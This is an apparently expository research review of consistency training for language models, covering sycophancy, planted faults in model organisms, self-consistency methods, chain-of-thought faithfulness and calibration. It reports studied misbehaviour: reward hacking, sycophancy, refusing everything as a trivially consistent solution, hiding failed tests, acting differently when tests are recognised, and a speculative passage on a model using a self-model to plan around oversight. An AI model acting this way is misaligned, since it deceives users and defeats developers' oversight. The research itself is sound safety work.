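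The third task was safety awareness, where the aim is to add something the model tends to leave out. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher also receives a system prompt with the warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the model learns to respond as if it had received this warning too. On safety facts from subject areas not used in training, on-policy training beat offline fine-tuning on two models and matched it on the third. But it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on answering harmless questions from 0.89 to 0.81.

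On-policy training also did less damage to general ability. Offline fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered GPT-OSS 20B's scores on science questions, instruction following and mathematics by 15 to 35 points, whereas on-policy training kept them within about seven points of the original. BCT against jailbreaks reduced the same model to single-digit accuracy on all three tests. Some of this damage may come from how the researchers ran BCT. In the jailbreak experiments, they used a learning rate ten times that of on-policy training, and they apparently left out the ordinary instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed in to preserve general ability.

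The on-policy sycophancy runs cost about $17 each, compared with $1.50 for the offline ones. Like BCT, the method provides no better training target if the original model gives a bad answer even without the cue.

A model trained on its own responses will probably still become less likely to mention the cue. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) explains that this kind of training suppresses tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the model does. A teacher that has not seen the user's suggestion will assign a very low probability to "the user is confident it's D", so training should discourage that sentence, as BCT does. Han and colleagues measure sycophancy only in final answers, so their results would not show the change.

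### Choosing what to match

| What has to match | Method | Covers behaviour nobody specified | Discourages mentioning the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a stored clean answer | BCT | Yes | Yes, in experiments |
| Probabilities of each next token | OPCT, *RAISED* | Yes | Probably |
| How often one outcome occurs | Rate matching | No | Much less than BCT |

Rate matching makes most sense when the outcome is easy to classify and the reasoning is worth reading. One such case is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Developers want it to act the same in tests and in real use, but still to write "this looks like a test" when it detects signs of one. Training it to copy responses from prompts that don't look like tests would discourage that sentence and deprive developers of one of their best warnings. A similar problem can arise with prompt injection. An agent that continues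 exactly as if the planted instructions were absent is safe from them, but it won't tell the user about them.

The disadvantage of rate matching is that developers have to name the trait in advance. If the trait is "says that few jobs would be lost", a model could say this equally often to Ana and Ben while giving Ana stronger evidence for it. Matching the whole response would count that difference as an error. For disguised harmful requests, where the model should refuse and has little need to discuss the disguise, whole-response matching is probably the better choice. The results so far favour doing it on-policy if the extra compute is acceptable. No experiment has compared on-policy training directly with rate matching, so the choice between them depends mostly on what each objective rewards.

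The developers of rate matching warn that any of these methods may make a model consistent only on the kind of prompts used in training. If another part of training still rewards flattery, the model may satisfy both pressures most easily by behaving consistently on prompts that resemble consistency tests and flattering users elsewhere. Test results would then be falsely reassuring. The developers are therefore cautious about adding consistency training to the main training process, and for now suggest keeping a consistency-trained copy alongside the main model and comparing the two. Where their behaviour differs, the main model may be responding to something that should not matter, although the extra training could have caused the difference in other ways.

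## When does consistency training make a model worse?

Consistency training makes a model worse when the behaviour it spreads is bad, or when the model learns to ignore information that should change its answer. In a large experiment on models with planted faults, it reduced some faults but tended to increase sycophancy. Under most of the methods, though, nearly all of that increase came from one model. Consistency training has also reduced sycophancy in models without planted faults.

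### Agreement without quality

A relation specifies only how answers compare with one another, so bad answers can still satisfy it. A φ that penalises disagreement gives the top score to a model that refuses every request, because it never contradicts itself, and to a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question. Pres and colleagues expect trivial solutions of this kind, such as models too cautious to make claims that could contradict each other.

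One suggested remedy is to add consistency training late, with a penalty for moving far from the existing policy. The other is to train on an ordinary objective at the same time, which works only if consistency does not get too much weight. Suppose a model scores an average of 0.8 for helpfulness and contradicts itself on 10% of pairs. If each contradiction subtracts λ, its total is 0.8 − 0.1λ. A model that refuses everything has a total of 0, so it scores higher when λ is above 8.

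The ordinary objective also penalizes only the faults that its grader can detect. If the grader can't detect that an answer is wrong, a model can repeat that answer everywhere and get the maximum score on both the ordinary objective and the consistency term.

Both problems arose in an early attempt to find out what a model knows without using any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. For each question, the probe gives a probability p⁺ that "yes" is the right answer and p⁻ that "no" is. Exactly one of them should be right, so training minimises

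[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe that outputs ½ for everything has a loss of zero. The method therefore adds a second loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero only when the probe is certain that one of the two answers is wrong.

This rules out the evasive solution but not the mistaken ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency structure as knowledge. For example, a probe that chose "yes" whenever the question mentioned an animal and "no" otherwise would be perfectly consistent and confident, whatever the right answers were. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ labellings with zero loss, and only one of them is entirely correct. In the paper's experiments, label-free methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised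 Elicitation* (2026) treats this as a problem for newer methods too, including internal coherence maximization.

### Seven methods and four planted faults

Harmful behaviour can also be consistent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects it. (The ICML conference lists the paper as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.) They made 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it, from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

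| Fault | Training that produced it | Average rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: gaming the grader instead of doing the task | Examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment: harmful behaviour far beyond the training topic | Subtly risky financial advice | 18% |
| Spurious correlation: relying on a misleading shortcut | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance went with a good rating | 40% |
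| Sycophancy: confirming a user's wrong answer | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it | 78% |

Each faulty model then produced its own training signal on new prompts, and Africa and Mani trained it on that signal and measured the fault again. Five of the methods generate labels for fine-tuning:

- Sample three answers and keep the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per token.
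- Generate three answers with different decoding procedures, which are ways of turning the model's probabilities into text, and let a separate ranking model choose.
- Keep an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Write a draft, then ask the model to improve it.
- Have the model score its answer from 0 to 5, and put the score in front of the answer.

The other two methods are BCT and ACT, which match a model's outputs or activations across clean and cued prompts.

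The table covers the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common, followed by the average change in the fault's rate in percentage points.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable sample | 44%, −2.8 | 45%, 0.0 | 28%, +2.2 | 12%, +4.2 |
| Different decoding, ranked | 80%, −27.7 | 38%, +0.2 | 61%, −3.9 | 42%, −1.7 |
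| Agreement across formats | 44%, −2.0 | 74%, −1.4 | 36%, +2.5 | 20%, +4.2 |
| Improved draft | 80%, −11.6 | 76%, −5.3 | 48%, +0.1 | 24%, +7.8 |
| Self-scored answer | 40%, −1.5 | 68%, −1.9 | 60%, −2.7 | 24%, +6.0 |
| BCT | 95%, −48.5 | 95%, −17.5 | 70%, −13.2 | 35%, +10.0 |
| ACT | 100%, −55.2 | 95%, −17.2 | 30%, +9.5 | 10%, +18.8 |

The best label-generating methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in 74% to 76%. None of the seven methods reduced sycophancy in more than 42% of runs. A low percentage doesn't show that most runs got worse, because runs with no change also count as not improved. Results for spurious correlations showed no overall pattern. Results also varied a lot between runs, and even the method that cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average had a standard deviation of 28.6 points.

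The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. Models trained with these methods scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, an exam where guessing earns 25%, compared with about 52% after the other methods. A model that can barely answer questions will also be bad at gaming a grader. But the extent of the damage is uncertain because the paper's capability tables conflict. The same 482 runs average about 52% when grouped by method and 33% when grouped by model.

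Africa and Mani got different results at 70 billion parameters, where they ran each of the five label-generating methods once on each of two models. Reward hacking didn't fall in any of the ten runs and rose by 23 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22 points. Ten runs on two closely related models can't establish a trend with size, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from small models hold for larger ones.

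Consistency training also affected behaviour it wasn't aimed at. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the paper's appendix reverses the scale and so describes the rise as an improvement in safety. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers, so the scores may have risen partly because the models had become more coherent.

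### Picking the highest-scoring sample

Some consistency methods sample k answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani work out when this makes the chosen answer worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is bad. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be bad as a single random answer, and increasing k never lowers the risk. If η never rises with the score, the chosen answer is no more likely to be bad than a random one, and increasing k never raises the risk.

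Suppose half of a model's answers score high and 60% of those are bad, while the other half score low and 20% of those are bad. A single answer is bad 40% of the time. With two samples, the chosen answer has a low score only if both do, which happens a quarter of the time. The bad rate is therefore

¾ × 60% + ¼ × 20% = 50%

With four samples, all four score low only one time in 16, and the bad rate is 57.5%. The last column of the table swaps the two bad rates, so high-scoring answers are the better ones.

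| Samples | Chosen answer scores high | Bad rate if high scores are worse | Bad rate if high scores are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 94% | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The proof uses only two facts. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, and the choice depends only on the score, so the chosen answer is as likely to be bad as any other answer with that score. The proposition applies to any scoring rule, including an outside reward model, but it covers only the labels, not how closely the model will imitate them.

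As a quick check before training, developers can score a batch of answers and see whether the bad ones tend to score highest. When Africa and Mani did this, they found little relationship in most cases between an answer's score and whether it was bad. For reward hacking on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the share of bad answers stayed between 47% and 56% across the range of scores. Selecting answers by score could not move the share outside that range, because the share among the selected answers is an average of these values. Selection is therefore a poor explanation for the average rise of 23 points at that size.

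### What the ablations point to

If selection matters little, something else about the labels must be changing the models. Africa and Mani ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time, and concluded that the main cause is training on the model's own outputs.

One experiment varied the number of samples on Llama 3.1 8B with planted reward hacking. Two of the three methods worked best with a single sample, even though that leaves nothing to select, and the third did nearly as well with one sample as with four. The size of the effects is unclear because the paper reports the model's starting rate as about 76% in one place and 22.8% in another.

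In another experiment, the model wrote one answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and then trained on those answers without scoring them. This self-training reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as most of the consistency methods did. The method that ranks answers from different decoding procedures still reduced reward hacking by 29 points more than self-training, so its labels seem to help.

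Plain self-training lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while the five label-generating methods raised it by an average of 4.1. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selection cause the rise, but the evidence for this is thin. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the self-training runs, not much better than the 24% for improved drafts and self-scored answers. Those two methods also had the largest average increases of the five, although neither chooses among several samples in the main experiment. The ranking method does choose, and sycophancy fell slightly under it. When an outside reward model made the choice, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, but the average increase was just 1.5 points.

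The source of the labels mattered too. Replacing half of the reward-hacking model's labels with labels from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model doubled the reduction, from 19.5% to 39%. Labels from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model shrank it from 24.9% to 2.4%. Both starting figures are for the same condition, with no labels replaced, so differences of about five points may be noise.

None of these experiments continued training on unrelated text. Further training on any text might gradually remove a recently planted fault, so the experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of training on the model's own outputs.

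Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. On their account, sycophancy is coherent because agreeing with the user works on every task, while reward hacking is brittle because each task requires a different way of cheating. They found that labels from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, but the measurement compares two models rather than one model under changed conditions. The difference may also partly reflect the tasks, since programs and word games leave more room for variation than confirming a sum.

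### From planted faults to ordinary models

The sycophancy result depends heavily on one model. The five label-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction tuning. The average increase across all five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters was 4.1 points, so the other four averaged only about 0.2. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the increase, and they advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training. The advice is sensible, though the comparison involves only one pair of models.

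Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to how the models behaved before consistency training. An ordinary model's answer to a clean prompt is usually not sycophantic, so training the model to copy that answer reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani had planted sycophancy in their models, which therefore learned to copy answers that were already sycophantic.

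BCT trains a model to behave on cued prompts as it does on clean ones. This helps when the cue causes the fault, but makes the model worse when the added text was improving its behaviour, as a safety warning might.

But the principle fits the sycophancy experiment badly. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The cued prompt rewrites the question and ends with "Is this right?", so the two prompts share almost no ending where ACT can match activations. The poor results may therefore come from how Africa and Mani set up the methods.

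Planted faults may also respond to training differently from faults that develop over long training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, six of them with emergent misalignment, and found that brief training on a narrow subject leaves obvious marks inside a model. A fault planted this way could be unusually easy to remove. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. Africa and Mani leave open whether their models are good stand-ins for deployed ones.

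Their experiments are convincing evidence that consistency training can reduce or worsen a model's faults, but much weaker evidence about which to expect in a deployed model. Their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the matter as unsettled. In its research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, AISI asks whether consistency training could remove misalignment from a model that starts out misaligned, and warns that some methods of this type could cause misalignment.

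### Lost sensitivity to context

A model can resist bad influences by resisting all influences, including those that should change its answer. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency constraints may hurt performance when an answer should depend on context, and they consider the boundary between robustness and rigidity an open empirical question.

Recent work on sycophancy shows why the boundary is hard to draw. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions and a claim that contradicted the answer the model would otherwise give. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the claim was right and the model's own answer was wrong.

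Claude Opus 5 appeared much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, but it was also much less responsive to trustworthy sources. Opus adopted 21% of the users' claims and 27% of the claims from trustworthy sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet. Prompts that told models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections.

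A low rate of adoption is not always a fault, because in half the cases the model's original answer was correct. A model with good reason to trust its own knowledge should sometimes reject a textbook. Shapira and colleagues argue that the right standard is the strength of the evidence available at the time, since the model can't know in advance which answer is correct.

Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to teach models to keep a correct answer when a user merely objected, then measured how often they corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, the rate of giving in to unsupported objections fell by 32.9 percentage points. The rate of correcting wrong answers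 fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as a personal belief.

Training on both kinds of example at once avoided this loss. Giving in still fell by 26.4 points on the same dataset, and corrections rose by 0.9 and 9.7 points. But across four models and four datasets, joint training failed to improve both abilities in seven of the 16 combinations.

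These interventions were not consistency training, but Gupta and colleagues found the same loss of selectivity after BCT and ACT, which made models ignore correct hints about as much as wrong ones. Ma and colleagues' joint training suggests that consistency training should also include examples where the answer ought to change.

Pres and colleagues also argue that some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile in high-stakes work if the model could explain its behaviour consistently. This is reasonable if the model only makes a few more ordinary mistakes, but harder to defend if a medical assistant keeps to its first diagnosis after seeing a new test result.

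### Objections to consistency as an aim

Consistency training may only replace one difficulty with another, since developers still have to define φ and collect groups of related prompts. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that the training only has to constrain behaviour the model can already produce. Their reply is persuasive for plain contradictions, but it helps less with deciding which differences between prompts should matter, and that decision caused the trouble with correct hints.

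If φ comes from human judgements, it can also inherit the weaknesses of ordinary human feedback. A model might learn to look consistent to the judge instead of being consistent, or comply strategically during training. Pres and colleagues think the danger is greater when people judge a model's explanations, because a plausible rationale easily persuades them. They recommend using human feedback sparingly and not as the gold standard. A program can check some relations in mathematics or formal logic, but no such checker exists for explanations of a model's motives, so the objection still mostly applies to them.

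A more speculative objection is that strong consistency training could encourage a model to develop a stable representation of itself. If a model has to behave consistently, and describe its behaviour correctly, across thousands of situations, representing what kind of system it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it would be more efficient than memorising each case. This self-model could help it recognise when developers are training or testing it, and so plan around their oversight. In the worst case, it would consistently pursue a bad aim while appearing well behaved under scrutiny.

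Pres and colleagues accept that this is possible and say that tests for deception and for awareness of being tested remain essential. They also argue that consistency could make oversight easier, because a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and because a deceptive strategy becomes harder to maintain as the range of consistency checks grows.

This reply depends on how much the checks cover, since a model may be consistent only on prompts that resemble them. Africa and Mani did not test models that scheme against their developers, but they expect scheming to be a coherent fault, the type they say consistency training strengthens. Pres and colleagues want developers to target particular harmful inconsistencies rather than seek perfect consistency. This narrower aim would put less pressure on a model to form a single account of itself.

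## Which relations other than sameness can be trained?

In principle, developers can train any relation that a program or another model can check. Researchers have trained models to reject claims that contradict accepted ones, to judge their own answers consistently and to describe their own behaviour. The gains are often large on examples like those used in training and smaller elsewhere. Developers can train calibration without comparing responses if each response includes both an answer and a confidence level, because each can then be scored on its own.

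### A template for relations

Pres and colleagues write many consistency functions in one form:

φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

R is a relation among the prompts and S is a relation among the answers. The arrow means "if R holds, S must hold", and 1[…] equals 1 when that statement is true and 0 when it is false. So φ is −1 when R holds but S does not, and 0 otherwise.

Training a model to ignore a user's opinion uses an invariance, where a change g to the prompt should leave the answer f(x) as it was:

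f(g(x)) = f(x)

An equivariance requires the answer to change in a particular way, g′:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

For example, if g changes a recipe request from four people to eight, g′ doubles the quantities. If g swaps the rivers in "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?", g′ changes "yes" to "no". A model that gives the same answer both times would pass an invariance test but fail this one.

### Accepting a fact and rejecting its contradiction

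Suppose a model has to label two claims true or false: that a bridge opened in 1932, and that it opened in 1950. R holds because the claims contradict each other, and S requires at least one of the answers to be "false". If the model answers "true" to the first claim with probability p and to the second with probability q, the expected value of φ is −pq.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the expected score is −0.54. If the trainer has just taught the model the 1932 date and ordinary training keeps p near 1, the expected score is about −q, so the model can improve it only by rejecting the 1950 date. If both probabilities can change, starting from 0.9 and 0.6, the gradient on the log-odds of the 1950 claim is four times as large as on those of the 1932 claim. Training therefore favours the claim the model already believes more strongly, whether or not it is right.

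The choice of S needs care. Pres and colleagues require the two answers to contradict each other, which for true-or-false questions means exactly one "true". Both claims in their Meiji example (that he was the last emperor and that his era was feudal) are false, so this rule would penalise a model that correctly rejected both. The rule suits a claim and its negation, but claims that can both be wrong need a looser one, "at least one false". However, a model can satisfy the looser rule by answering "false" to everything.

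Teaching a model a new fact doesn't reliably make it reject the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and then on the same sentences with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check a proposed cure, they tended to accept both the old and new answers, since no training sentence had ruled out the old one.

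They looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with questions about the weekly US singles chart. Both were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. GPT 5.4 wrongly accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later weeks, as expected if old answers lingered. Gemini 3 Flash made both errors about equally often, which could simply mean that it confuses neighbouring charts.

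### Deductive closure training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use a model's own grasp of logic to produce the missing training sentences:

1. Start with a seed statement, taken from a trusted source or written by the model.
2. Ask the model for statements that the seed implies and statements that it contradicts.
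3. Have the model estimate, separately for each statement, the probability that it is true.
4. Find the most probable set of true and false labels that respects every implication and contradiction.
5. Fine-tune the model on the results.

One seed is the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Suppose the model gives this claim a probability of 60%, the implied claim that the UK is famous for country music 30%, and the contradicting claim that country music began in the American South 90%. If the seed is true, the implied claim must be true and the contradicting claim false, so the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the implied claim can be false and the contradicting claim true, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The method therefore labels the seed false, even though the model rated it more likely true than false. When the seed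 comes from a trusted source, the method keeps its label as "true" and discards any claims that conflict with it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Its accuracy at checking factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels. When they left out step 4, accuracy was 77.5%.

They also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The last two rows of the table follow from their published accuracy figures.

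| Model's answers to the pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| "True" to both | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| "False" to both | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% |

Akyürek and colleagues count a pair as incoherent only when the model answers "true" to both statements, and the share of such pairs fell by 15 percentage points. But answering "false" to both is also incoherent for these pairs, and that share rose by nine points. The total share of incoherent pairs therefore fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%, so the method improved accuracy more than coherence.

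Deductive closure training also helped the model draw conclusions from new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, the model correctly answered 0.7% of questions that required combining them with other knowledge. The best version of deductive closure training raised this to 41.7%. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. In another test, the model learned who a celebrity's parent was and then had to name the parent's child. Accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, though accuracy at naming the parent fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

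### Does a model accept its own answers?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. The generator is the model answering a question, and the validator is the same model judging the answer.

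A validator that approves everything would agree with the generator every time. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked the generator for a wrong answer, which the validator had to reject. On other tasks, they had the validator choose between two texts in random order. Guessing gives 50% agreement on either test.

In June 2023, GPT-4's responses agreed with each other 76% of the time on average, ranging from about 95% on trivia and rewriting to 52% on following a persona that conflicted with the task.

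To improve consistency, the researchers kept only the pairs in which generator and validator agreed, fine-tuned the model on those pairs, and repeated the process. After three rounds, the average consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, rose from 65% to 94%. Fine-tuning on all the pairs left it at 63%. The answers and the judgements also became more accurate, although the researchers used no ground-truth labels.

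This test covers only answers that the model writes itself. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, used a stricter test that compares the two roles over many candidate answers. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gave "fruit" as its likeliest completion of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The RankAlign method takes two question-and-answer pairs and trains the validator to rank them as the generator does:

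loss = −log σ(β[log P("Yes" | w) − log P("Yes" | l)])

Here w is the validator's question about the answer to which the generator assigns the higher probability, l is its question about the other answer, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The correlation between generator and validator scores rose by an average of 31.8 points on a 100-point scale. On a synonym task, however, Gemma almost completely lost the ability to generate correct answers.

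A later paper explains why the two scores shouldn't simply match. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good validator should approve both, but a generator asked for an example will name helium far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. The corrected score is

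log P(answer | asked for a right one) − log P(answer | asked for a wrong one)

Suppose the model names helium 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something else. For oganesson, the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. The model is 100 times more likely to name either gas when asked for a noble gas than when asked for something else, so the two gases have equal corrected scores.

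Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from how researchers measure it. On a task of naming members of categories, the correction alone raised Gemma 2 9B's correlation from 32 to 48 before any training. Training the generator's corrected scores to follow the validator helped further, though RankAlign did about as well on this task. On a Python coding test, the correlation for Gemma 4 31B reached 76, compared with 49 for the best earlier method. On one instruction-following test, the 2024 filtering method lowered the correlation from 36 to 1. But all these results come from ranking answers collected in advance, so they don't show that the model's own first answers improved.

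### Descriptions that fit behaviour

Suppose a coding model says it would always tell the user about a failed test, but it hides 40% of failures. Training can correct the description, so that the model says it sometimes hides them. This makes the model more honest about itself but no better at reporting failures. Training can also use the description as the target and teach the model to report every failure.

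Pres and colleagues call the first approach self-description and the second self-alignment. They note that models often claim better traits than they show, which makes self-alignment attractive. Self-alignment works badly when the description is worse than the behaviour, as with a model that gives good medical advice but says it refuses all medical questions. If the description and the behaviour can both change at once, a model might converge on behaviour that is easy to describe, such as refusing everything and saying so. Holding one of them fixed prevents this and makes each update ordinary training towards a fixed target.

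They also suggest asking a model for a prompt that would make it break a given rule, and rewarding the model if the prompt works when the developers try it. The developers could then use successful attacks as examples to train the model to resist them. They report no experiment on this proposal.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what happens inside a model. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on text such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the next word changed and to what. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and recorded the new answer. They then fine-tuned models to predict these results. The table shows how often the predictions were completely right.

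| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although removing it did so in about half. Training on a few tens of thousands of examples corrected most of this underestimate.

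Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, because Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did. But having similar internal states may be enough to explain a model well. When models described which inputs activate particular features of Llama 3.1 8B, in a third task, the closely related Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, and both beat a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers kept the explained model frozen, so the trained copy describes the model as it was before this training.

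### Reasoning that predicts the next answer

Another way to test a model's account of itself is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this test to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers:

1. Ask the model a question with a cue, such as a user's opinion, and ask it again without the cue.
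2. Show a second model, the simulator, the first prompt with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, treat the reasoning as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model towards the faithful reasoning and away from the unfaithful version.

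In one example, a user describes eating a spouse's last doughnut and suggests this was fine. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning and agreed, but did not admit that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it still agreed, but first wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it was adjusting its answer to fit the user's view. The method doesn't try to make the model less sycophantic. BCT does roughly the opposite, making a model follow cues less often but also mention them less.

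On logic questions, the simulator could detect 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the detection rate and the rate of correct clearances into one score by taking the geometric mean. This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The gains carried over to new cues and datasets, and accuracy fell by only a point or two.

The method worked less well on cues that argued against an option. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues that warned against one. Learning to admit certain influences also did little to make the model better at explaining its behaviour in general. When the second prompt was a related question instead of the same question without a cue, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets it rose only because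 the answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning.

Training only the internal states behind an explanation is not enough to make the explanation faithful. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), consistency training made a program checker's verdict readable from a model's activations with almost perfect accuracy, but the model could still write a fluent explanation of an unrelated algorithm. Hase and Potts avoid this problem by training on the words of the explanation.

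### Calibration from single responses

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated, but scoring each answer separately is enough to train calibration.

Let q be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score charges a penalty of (q − a)². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

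p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 1.0. The grader therefore rewards accurate confidence without ever comparing two responses.

The penalty alone would reward a model for giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer:

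reward = a − (q − a)²

When the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being right, the expected reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is right half the time earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0.

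They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the same model trained only on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier penalty | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
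| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, same models | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, trained separately | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, but a gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same reward.

An objective that scores the confidence stated with an answer is pointwise because the answer and its confidence are in the same response. If the model states its accuracy on mathematics questions separately, scoring that claim requires a relational objective. A model that claims 30% accuracy but does better can then reduce its Brier penalty by answering more questions wrongly. Trainers can avoid this by using the score to update only the claim.

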